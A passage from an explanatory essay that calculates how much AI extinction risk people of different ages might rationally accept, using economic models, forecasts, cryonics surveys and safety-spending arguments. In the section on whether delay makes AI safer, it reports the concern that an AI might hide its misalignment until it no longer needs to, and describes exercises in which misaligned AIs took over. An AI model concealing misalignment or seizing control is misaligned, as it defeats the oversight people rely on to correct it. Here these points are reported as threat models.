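| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

*Cutoffs from Jones.*

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people in rich countries already have most of what money can give them. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect the chance of being alive. The discounting formula gives nearly the same answer with no income gain. At Jones's effective discount rate of 1 percent, a constant 1 percent death rate makes life worth 50 discounted years, and half that rate makes it worth 67. The breakeven risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent.

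Jones assumes a 1 percent annual death rate at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real death rates double about every eight years in adulthood, so halving them would add only seven or eight years to a 20-year-old's life. A much larger gain would require AI to slow or stop ageing. If AI only halved death rates, the breakeven risk would be roughly 8 percent for the 20-year-old, a little under 40 percent for the 85-year-old and 50 percent for the patient.

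Jones's results also cast doubt on the assumption that life after AI would be twice as good. With a γ of 2, infinite income would make a year of life in the United States only 17 percent better, raising its value from 6 to 7. If wealth were the only improvement, the 20-year-old's launch-now threshold at a 3 percent discount rate would be about 3 percent instead of 11. Most of a doubling would have to come from things money can't buy today, such as the end of chronic illness. Poorer people would gain more from wealth alone. Unlimited income would make a year 3.5 times as good for someone living on a fifth of average US consumption.

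Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner who maximises society's welfare. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and the curvature of utility over income is 1.5. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent.) The limit falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a curvature of 2 and rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility.

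The planner's 0.28 percent limit depends on an extremely high value for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their published limits are consistent with people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, a year of life in the main example is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using six instead would raise the planner's limit to about 16 percent.

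Growiec and Prettner's calculation also leaves out longer lives. They accept that AI might reduce other dangers, but argue that humanity's background risk of extinction is tiny compared with the risk from AI. That may justify the omission for a planner concerned only with the survival of the species, but not for a self-interested 85-year-old, who has about an 8 percent chance of dying this year from causes that don't threaten humanity.

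### Does life after 70 add much?

All these calculations assume that an 85-year-old would benefit from more life. Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which concerns whether someone has had as many years as other people normally get. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would be 500 years, but on the full cup view, years after about 70 would still add little.

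On a strict version of this view, years after 70 are worth nothing. A 20-year-old can expect about 47 years before 70 without AI and about 49 if AI succeeds, so their now-or-never breakeven falls from 96 to 4 percent. An 85-year-old has nothing at stake, since neither dying today nor living another 1,400 years would matter. If they cared even slightly about the ordinary years they still expect, and not at all about the extra centuries, their breakeven would be zero. The 20-year-old would then accept more risk than the 85-year-old, reversing the usual order. A dying 40-year-old would still accept a risk of about 98 percent, because without AI they would miss most of the years they could have had before 70.

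In a milder version, each year after 70 is worth a tenth of an earlier one. The 20-year-old's breakeven is then about 74 percent, but the 85-year-old's remains 99.6 percent, because the years they could lose and the years they could gain fall in value by the same proportion. Younger people would have a higher breakeven than older people only if people valued extra years after 70 much less than the years they would have had at that age anyway.

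Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He thinks people confuse age with what usually comes with it today, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden. If AI restored an 85-year-old's health and their friends could expect to live on too, he sees no reason why more years would lose their value. This is persuasive about the miseries of old age, but some people may still feel that a life needs an ending, however healthy they are.

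He also cites evidence that very old people value their lives even in poor health. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American hospitals. They asked patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. Fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69 percent would give up a month at most. On average, patients thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, which implies a quality weight of 0.81. But 6 percent would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

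Relatives and others who might have to decide for these patients tended to misjudge their wishes. About a fifth underestimated, by three months or more, how much time a patient would want to keep. Asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41 percent of the patients would give up no time at all. Tsevat suggested that people adapt to conditions they once thought unbearable.

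This is good evidence against assuming that old, sick people have little to lose. It is weaker evidence about the full cup view, because the question compares two kinds of life at the same age. Someone who thought all life after 80 was worth little could still refuse to exchange a year of it for nine months in better health. Two other findings are more relevant to that view. The patients who gave up the least time were also more likely to want resuscitation, so they seemed to want to go on living. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* also reports that, in studies at five centres, people who cared more about prolonging life gave up fewer years for better health.

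The sample also excluded hospice patients and others who were terminally ill, so it doesn't show how the patient with six months to live would answer. The closest evidence is an earlier study of people with HIV or AIDS by Tsevat's team, which the Los Angeles Times also describes. Many participants refused to trade time for better health, and their answers stayed stable as the disease progressed.

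Larger surveys are less favourable to old age. *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences* (Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues, 1999) studied 17,707 American outpatients and found that older patients valued their current health less than younger ones did, mostly because their health was worse. *A note on the relationship between age and health-related quality of life* (Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used British interviews in which people of all ages rated the same imaginary illnesses, and found that the oldest respondents gave the lowest ratings.

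These surveys fit Bostrom's explanation reasonably well. Older people seem to dislike bad health at least as much as younger people do, which would make a treatment that restored their health more attractive and raise the risk they could accept. At a 3 percent discount rate, an 85-year-old in full health has a now-or-never breakeven of 84 percent. The breakeven rises to 87 percent for one who rates their health at 0.81, the average among Tsevat's patients, and to 92 percent for one who rates it at 0.5. None of these researchers asked whether people would want to live for another thousand years in good health.

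## Put in current forecasts of AI's arrival and danger

A breakeven is useful only to someone who also has an estimate of the real risk and of when AI will arrive.

### One person's future, simulated in 2023

In 2023, the forum writer born in 2001, whose five-year treatment lag appeared earlier, combined the risk from AGI and its arrival date in a year-by-year simulation of the writer's own life. Until AGI arrives, the yearly chance of dying comes from the US life table for men. The arrival date comes from a curve fitted to forecasts on the website Metaculus, with a median of 2034. The chance of surviving AGI is the writer's own guess, which rises the later AGI comes and levels out at 98 percent. If people survive, there is an 80 percent chance that ageing eventually ends, after the treatment lag.

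Each run ended in one of five ways. The writer died before AGI in 10 percent of runs and from AGI in 35 percent. In 11 percent they survived AGI but no cure for ageing came, and in 1 percent they died while waiting for one. In the remaining 43 percent they lived until ageing was cured. Someone who lived until AGI arrived therefore had about a 39 percent chance of dying from it (35/90).

People born earlier were more likely to die before AGI. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were dying from AGI and living to see ageing solved.

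The writer called these assumptions relatively pessimistic and also tried more conventional ones, with a median AGI arrival date of 2056 and a risk that started at 15 percent in 2023 and fell steadily to 1 percent by 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then dropped to between 1 and 4 percent for most people, and the most likely outcomes were dying before AGI arrived or living to see ageing solved.

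The forecasts behind both versions are more than three years old. In 2023, the median date was 11 years away. In 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2030, four years from now.

### When forecasters expect AGI

About 1,900 people contributed to that Metaculus forecast. They put a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. In a separate Metaculus forecast, the median time from a weaker form of AGI to superintelligence is 28 months.

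Specialists surveyed in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, said 2047. The experts' overall median is about 2057 after including the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century.

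Part of the gap comes from a demanding definition. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

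The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The group estimates that AI would need another 18 months at full speed to beat top human experts at virtually every mental task.

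These last forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A deliberate slowdown would change the arrival date, so an early forecast date is not evidence that waiting is pointless.

### How dangerous they think it is

Estimates of the danger differ even more than the dates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

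In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Paul Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment becomes more robust, and says most people could then die.

Survey estimates are generally lower. In a 2023 survey described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of researchers at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most therefore put the chance below 10 percent. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That number deserves some suspicion,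 because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humans went extinct.

These figures need two adjustments before they can be compared with a breakeven. First, a breakeven is a risk *given that AI is launched*, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a fixed decade in which AGI might not arrive. If there is a 75 percent chance that it does, as Metaculus suggests, his 10 percent becomes 13 percent. Second, some people count losing control of society as "doom" even if people survive. If half of all people would die in an AI takeover, as Greenblatt guesses, a 20 percent chance of takeover is a 10 percent chance of death for any one person.

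If the 20-year-old stands to gain 1,400 years and has no other chance of having AI, their breakeven risk is 96 percent, higher than every estimate here except Yampolskiy's. His estimate is so high that even the dying patient, whose breakeven is 99.96 percent, would refuse. If the 20-year-old stands to gain 20 years, their breakeven is 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range.

If the risk falls 10 percent a year, the highest risk at which a self-interested person would launch now is about zero at age 20, 3 percent at 50 and 43 percent at 85, so people of different ages would choose differently even at much lower risks. At Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, the 20-year-old and the 50-year-old would wait and the 85-year-old would launch. At the Metaculus figure of 1 percent, the 50-year-old would launch too.

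### The five endings at 20, 50 and 85

The old simulation can be redone by hand with a single arrival date. This version assumes that AGI arrives in four years and has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and it keeps the writer's assumptions about ageing. A 50-year-old has a 98.3 percent chance of living four years. Multiplying that by the 80 percent chance of surviving AGI and the 80 percent chance of an end to ageing gives 63 percent. About one in 22 of those people would die during the treatment lag, which leaves a 60 percent chance of living to be treated.

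| | 2023 simulation, born 2001 | Aged 20 now | Aged 50 now | Aged 85 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% | 0.3% | 2% | 33% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Survives AGI, but no cure for ageing ever comes | 11% | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 20% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% | 64% | 60% | 23% |

*The first column of results comes from the simulation. The others are own calculations for AGI in four years at a 20 percent risk, using US death rates for both sexes combined. Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

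Changing the risk changes all three people's chances of seeing ageing solved by the same proportion. At a 1 percent risk, their chances would be 79, 74 and 29 percent, and at a 75 percent risk they would be 20, 19 and 7 percent.

A later arrival date lowers the chance more for older people. If AGI came in 2050, with the risk still at 20 percent, the 20-year-old's chance would fall only from 64 to 60 percent, the 50-year-old's from 60 to 41 percent, and the 85-year-old's to almost zero. At 85, even the spread within the Metaculus forecast matters a great deal. An 85-year-old has a 90 percent chance of being alive in March 2028, 67 percent in November 2030 and 24 percent in October 2036. The patient with six months to live has only a 7 percent chance of being alive in March 2028.

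### Why short timelines weaken the case for speed

One forum commenter argued that "simple math" should make selfish people support accelerating AI even if the risk is high. The commenter's example is someone over 50 who thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. This person will probably die within about 40 years, before medicine can save them, if AI isn't accelerated, but acceleration would give them an even chance of a very long and happy life.

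The arithmetic is right if the alternative is AI in 40 years. A 50-year-old has about a 27 percent chance of living that long, so a launch today with a 50 percent chance of going well is better for them than a perfectly safe launch in 40 years.

Another commenter replied that the argument fails for anyone who expects AGI in two to five years and superintelligence a year or two later. On that timeline, the 50-year-old will very likely be alive when AI arrives anyway, so speeding it up would mostly add to the danger. The first commenter agreed that the conclusion depends on when AI would otherwise arrive and how much acceleration adds to the risk.

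If AI is four years away, the same 50-year-old has a 98.3 percent chance of living to see it. Launching today at a 50 percent risk is better for them only if the risk in four years would still be above about 49 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At 70, the risk would have to fall by about five points, and at 85 by about 24. The commenter's advice would therefore suit many selfish people in their late eighties, but hardly anyone aged 50.

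The earlier formula also gives the extra risk worth taking to get AI one year sooner. If AI is due in four years with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the person now aged 50 has about a 0.5 percent chance of dying in the year saved, and the person now aged 85 has about an 11 percent chance. Multiplying these by the 80 percent chance of a successful launch gives the extra risk each would accept, about 0.4 percentage points for the 50-year-old and 9 for the 85-year-old. The 20-year-old would accept almost none.

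Only a launch within months would help the patient much. Moving the launch from four years away to three would raise their chance of living to see it only from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 400.

### Does more time make AI safer?

All these answers depend on how quickly the risk falls while people wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. There are only a handful of expert guesses about the risk with and without extra time.

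In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent if companies go at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats the second case as a 12-month pause. For that pause to account for the lower risk, a year of safety research has to cut the rate of danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

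Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies race, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even with a slowdown of about a decade (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, interview recorded in July 2026). Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort and 7 percent with ten years of lead time and strong international cooperation.

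| Estimate | Risk without the extra time | Risk with it | Extra time | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, as modelled by Gan | 75% | 40% | 1 year | 47% |
| Greenblatt | 75% | 7% | 10 years | 21% |
| Kokotajlo, starting from his group's 75% | 75% | 15% | 10 years | 15% |
| 2023 simulation, conventional version | 15% | 1% | 37 years | 7% |

*The yearly rates are own calculations.*

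The 10 percent a year used in many of the earlier examples is towards the cautious end of this range. But the first three estimates come from a small circle of researchers who follow each other's work. Greenblatt's best case also involves far more effort and cooperation than his worst, so the fall from 75 to 7 percent isn't due to time alone.

Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, because an AI that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Researchers therefore can't just test for failures and fix them one by one, and may have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. He hopes researchers could first build trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability and then have enormous numbers of them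 work on the rest.

Extra time can also be wasted or even harmful. Gan distinguishes the danger of *using* a model of a given ability, which builds up every month, from the danger of *training* a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Going slower adds months of danger from use, so delay increases the total risk if safety research achieves nothing in that time.

Something similar happened in role-playing exercises that Kokotajlo's group ran. In about two of them, governments restricted computing power for several years, but researchers made little progress on alignment, partly because few people could work with the AIs. A new US administration then removed the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Exercises that began with the United States and China wanting a slow and open approach went much better on average. One player decides whether the AIs are aligned in these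 exercises, so they are better evidence about how a slowdown might collapse than about how fast research would reduce the risk.

If the more hopeful estimates are right, waiting benefits even very old people. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75 percent risk. A shared limit on their research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. If that period began today, an 85-year-old would have a 22 percent chance of living to see the race succeed, and a 51 percent chance of living to see the slow version succeed. The slow version would be better for them as long as its risk stayed below about 58 percent. The patient would prefer the race, although it gives them only about a 1 percent chance of living to see it succeed.

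The following table shows how far the risk would have to fall within a year to make a one-year delay worthwhile for a person, depending on the risk today.

| Risk today | 20-year-old | 50-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no fall needed | 32% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 10% | no fall needed | 3% | 76% | never worthwhile |
| 20% | no fall needed | 1% | 34% | never worthwhile |
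| 50% | no fall needed | 0.3% | 8% | never worthwhile |
| 75% | no fall needed | under 0.1% | 3% | never worthwhile |

*Own calculations of the fall as a share of today's risk, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success, no discounting and no treatment lag.*

The uncertainty about how fast safety research reduces the risk matters most to the 85-year-old. At a risk of 20 percent, they should wait if a year cuts the risk by 47 percent, but not if it cuts it by 7, 15 or 21 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, they should wait unless a year cuts it by only 7 percent. The 20-year-old would wait at any of these rates, and so would the 50-year-old unless today's risk is very low. The patient would wait a year for a perfect solution only if today's risk were above 86 percent.

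A person who is unsure how fast safety research will reduce the risk can use the average rate for a one-year wait, but over longer periods that is too optimistic. Suppose the research is equally likely to cut the risk by 20 percent a year or to achieve nothing. A steady cut of 10 percent a year would leave 35 percent of the original risk after a decade, but the average across the two possibilities is 55 percent. A 50 percent risk would therefore fall to about 28 percent instead of 17. The 50-year-old should still prefer a launch in ten years to one today, because their chance of being alive after a successful launch would rise from 50 percent to 68. The 85-year-old's chance would fall from 50 percent to 17, so a ten-year wait would be a mistake for them even if the research went well.

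## Compare faster AI with other ways to stay alive

A gamble on faster AI can be better than doing nothing but worse than another option. Preserving the brain after death, slowing ageing with ordinary medicine and paying for safety research might all improve a person's chances, and none requires launching AI earlier.

### What each option changes

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the forum post with the simulated futures, lists six things a person could do.

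| Option | Effect on the person's chances |
|---|---|
| Work on AI safety | Less likely to die from AGI |
| Live healthily and avoid danger | Less likely to die before AGI |
| Preserve the brain after death | Death before AGI might not be final |
| Delay AGI | Less likely to die from AGI, more likely to die before it |
| Accelerate AGI | Less likely to die before AGI, more likely to die from it |
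| Do nothing | None |

The writer guesses that healthy living adds about one percentage point to a person's chance of survival, and that one person's safety work achieves at least a few "microdooms". A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone. Each one saves about 8,000 people now alive, on average, but adds only one in a million to the worker's own chance of survival, so a purely selfish person would gain far more from giving up smoking.

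If AGI is four years away, the 20-year-old has a 0.3 percent chance of dying first, so healthy living can raise their chance of living until AGI by at most 0.3 percentage points. Cutting the 85-year-old's death rate by a tenth would raise their chance from 67 to 70 percent.

The post argues that safety work and healthy living are much better than accelerating AI, even for the vast majority of selfish people. To check this, we can compare the value of an earlier launch with that of averting one microdoom. At a 20 percent risk, AI would have to arrive about two hours sooner to be worth as much to a 50-year-old, six minutes sooner for the 85-year-old and 20 seconds sooner for the patient. The 20-year-old gains nothing from an earlier launch at that risk.

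Suppose 10,000 people are doing the work that leads to AGI in four years, and each brings it forward equally, by about three and a half hours. That speedup is worth less than two microdooms to the 50-year-old, so a safety job is probably the better choice. It is worth about 35 microdooms to the 85-year-old, so the post's advice may be wrong for selfish people of that age.

### Could anyone revive a preserved brain?

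Brain preservation, also known as cryonics or biostasis, uses cold or chemical fixatives to stop the brain decaying after legal death, in the hope that future technology can restore the person. Organisations report that they have preserved several hundred people and signed up thousands more, but nobody has yet revived anyone who was preserved.

The idea depends on long-term memory being stored in the brain's physical structure. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient and stop the heart for about 30 minutes. The brain's electrical activity stops too, yet patients routinely recover with their memories intact.

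*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about brains preserved under ideal conditions. The median estimates were a 41 percent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and a 40 percent chance that it could serve as the basis for an emulation, a digital copy that would behave like the original. The second estimate rose to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded the brain's activity during life.

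Respondents disagreed more sharply than these medians suggest. On decoding memories, their answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Specialists in memory storage gave a median of 30 percent and other neuroscientists 50 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. Only 7 percent of the general group and 12 percent of the specialists responded. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so the authors have an interest in the subject. Their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, however, which should have limited the bias.

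Doctors were more sceptical. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain looked intact down to the connections between cells. The 334 American physicians surveyed gave a median chance of 25.5 percent that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day. When asked more generally whether preservation might allow revival, 28 percent called it plausible and 47 percent implausible.

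Both surveys assumed excellent preservation, which is hard to achieve. In 2026, researchers at the company Nectome reported preserving whole pig brains in fine detail. They had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping, and the method failed when they started at around 18 minutes. Nectome announced a human version in *Less Dead* and expects bodies to remain stable for hundreds of years in the cold. The pig result concerns only the brain's structure. A different team restored electrical activity to frozen mouse brain tissue in 2025, according to Future Timeline (2026), but only in small samples.

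The time limit makes a planned death a great advantage. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports that Nectome's plan relies on Oregon's assisted-dying law and that ethicists worry about combining assisted death with a commercial service. The law covers terminally ill adults, so the patient with six months to live might qualify, but an 85-year-old in ordinary health would not. A 20-year-old who died in a car crash would probably reach the preservation team too late.

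Even with an assisted death, preservation can't legally begin until the heart has stopped. Of the physicians surveyed, 44 percent would allow it to begin earlier, once the patient was unconscious, and 29 percent would not. About 71 percent would let doctors prescribe a blood thinner beforehand to prevent clots that could block the preservative.

Cost is another barrier for patients who have to pay out of pocket. If a year of life is worth $250,000, Jones's figure for the United States, a 10 percent chance of another 20 years would be worth $500,000, more than many dying people could afford.

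### How preservation changes the breakeven

Write c for the chance that preservation works for someone who dies during the wait, meaning that they are eventually revived if the later launch succeeds. The survival probability S(D) in the delay formula then becomes S(D) + c × (1 − S(D)), and the breakeven for launching today is about

p ≈ 1 − [S(D) + c × (1 − S(D))] × (1 − q),

where q is the risk after the wait. The table shows the effect on a ten-year wait that would reduce the risk to 5 percent.

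| Chance that preservation works | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 71% | 90.5% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 60% | 76% |
| 40% | 5.5% | 49% | 62% |

*Own calculations of the highest risk worth accepting today, using the approximate formula and a steady hazard for the patient.*

The patient's breakeven falls the most because they are almost certain to die during the wait. The survey medians are too high to use as c because they leave out several things that could go wrong. If the 85-year-old has a 50 percent chance of dying somewhere that allows good preservation, a 40 percent chance that the brain retains enough information, and a 50 percent chance that storage lasts and somebody revives them, c is 10 percent.

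Multiplying the chances like this may be too pessimistic. McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, argues in *How likely is brain preservation to work* that the steps aren't independent, because they all depend on whether the basic idea is sound. If it is, people will probably come to recognise this, which makes lasting storage and revival more likely. The manner of death is a more independent risk. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* treats it as a real uncertainty, but not one large enough to justify dismissing preservation.

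Preservation also removes the patient's need to hurry, because they could wait in storage for decades until the risk from AI approaches zero. If preservation has a 40 percent chance of working, launching today is better for them only if it has more than about a 40 percent chance of success. The highest AI risk at which they would favor launching now therefore falls from 95 to about 60 percent, assuming that storage is safe and they don't mind the delay. For the 85-year-old, if the risk is 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from about one year to three.

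A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic favours cryonics. Someone willing to face a 97 percent risk of death for a chance of living 1,400 years should be at least as interested in a procedure with a 97 percent chance of failure. Preservation also happens after the person has died, so it need not shorten their life, and its failure doesn't kill anyone else.

Another commenter objected that friendly AI might still offer better odds. If cryonics has a 10 percent chance of making someone immortal and AI has a 20 percent chance, AI looks like the better bet. But a person can sign up for cryonics and still benefit if AI goes well. A third commenter therefore replied that the chance that cryonics works should be compared with how much accelerating AI would *increase* a person's chances.

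Suppose AI is due in four years with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Getting it a year sooner at no extra risk would raise the patient's chance of benefiting by only about 0.2 percentage points. Preservation with a 1 percent chance of working would add 0.8 points. For the 85-year-old, preservation would need about a 25 percent chance of working to help as much as getting AI a year sooner. Neither option does much for the 20-year-old, who will almost certainly still be alive in four years.

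### Reasons to doubt preservation

Preservation can protect someone from dying before AI arrives, but a hostile AI would also kill preserved people, as one forum user pointed out. The formula already allows for this, since the preserved person benefits only if the later launch succeeds.

A preserved person would also depend on strangers who might prefer to create new people rather than revive preserved ones. Another forum user put the consensus on cryonics at a few percent, partly for this reason, and someone asked whose consensus that was. The surveys partly answer this by showing that many scientists think a brain could retain the necessary information, but they provide little evidence on whether anyone would use it.

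Revival might also mean being copied digitally. The median neuroscientist expected the first human emulation around 2125, with a 10 percent chance by 2075. Some people would regard such a copy as themselves, while others would see it as a new person with their memories. For people in the second group who care only about their own survival, c is zero however well the technology works.

Bostrom thinks there is a "somewhat decent chance" that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, and have done so for decades. Yet hardly anyone uses them. He sees formidable social obstacles, and says a long separation from family and society makes cryonics less attractive. A forum user said their 95-year-old grandfather in India didn't want cryonics, and that local facilities stored only organs and eggs. Another commenter preferred a cure for ageing because a preserved person still has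 to grow old, fall ill and die first.

### Better medicine without transformative AI

Ordinary medicine could make waiting safer by lowering death rates. Bostrom explores an extreme case in which they fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as developers can build AGI but before they deploy it. He then recalculates the best pause, still assuming that life after AI is twice as good and that people are mildly risk-averse.

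| Risk when the pause begins | Death rate of 1 in 40, 3% discount rate | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 3% discount rate | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

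*Best pause, from Bostrom's tables, for AGI available today and safety progress of 5 percent a year in the third stage of the pause.*

At a 3 percent discount rate, Bostrom finds the pauses longer "but not dramatically so". One reason is that most of the safety gains come early in the pause. Another is that the discount rate stays at 3 percent even when the death rate is close to zero, so their sum falls only from 5.5 to 3.1 percent a year. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the sum falls to 1.6 percent, and the best pause can last decades.

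The 20-year-old already has a death rate of 1 in 1,400, so the last two columns also show roughly how long a 20-year-old would want to pause today. This holds at least for the shorter pauses, which end before ageing raises the person's death rate much.

The improvement can affect the decision before it arrives. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now.

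One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom models safety progress in detail but discusses medicine without superintelligence only briefly, although he admits that it could delay the best launch date considerably. The commenter argued that Bostrom's main recommendations to launch at once therefore assume almost no chance of a breakthrough.

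Bostrom acknowledged that his reply contained no numbers. He said progress on longevity had been slow, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to lower death rates worldwide. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, so he thought any pause should come as late as possible. He also agreed that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, his approach would favour developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

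How much the missing probability matters depends on the person. Suppose a treatment arrived in five years and halved the 85-year-old's death rate from then on. Suppose also that waiting ten years would cut the AI risk to 5 percent. The treatment would then lower the highest risk they should accept today from 78 to 65 percent, or to about 75 percent if it had only a 20 percent chance of arriving.

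The 20-year-old has much longer to benefit. If a treatment arrived in 20 years and halved their death rate from age 40, their chance of surviving the next 50 years would rise from about 79 to 88 percent. The risk they should accept today to avoid a 50-year wait would then fall by about eight percentage points. A treatment could help the patient wait only if it treated their own illness and arrived within months.

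The evidence doesn't justify counting on a breakthrough soon. Low doses of the drug rapamycin lengthen the lives of laboratory animals, and researchers have been testing it in a large study of dogs. Some evidence also suggests that treatment can stop the thymus, an organ that produces immune cells, from shrinking with age. But no drug has yet been proven to slow ageing in people.

Amodei is far more hopeful. In August 2026 he wrote on X that, with AI's help, it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. A cure that took the full ten years would still come too late for most 85-year-olds.

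More money might speed up longevity research. One commenter suggested spending $200 billion a year on it instead of on AI, with almost no risk of extinction. Another replied that AI would probably still do more for longevity, because humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has ever spent that much on ageing research.

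### Paying to make AI safer

Spending on safety could reduce the risk without changing the launch date. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much people who care only about themselves should spend. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

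US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to that person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the money removes the whole risk.

In the model, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. They choose the amounts that maximise

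u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the value of consumption now, V is the value of life after the dangerous period, β is a discount factor, and δ(x) is the risk of extinction, given by

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent.

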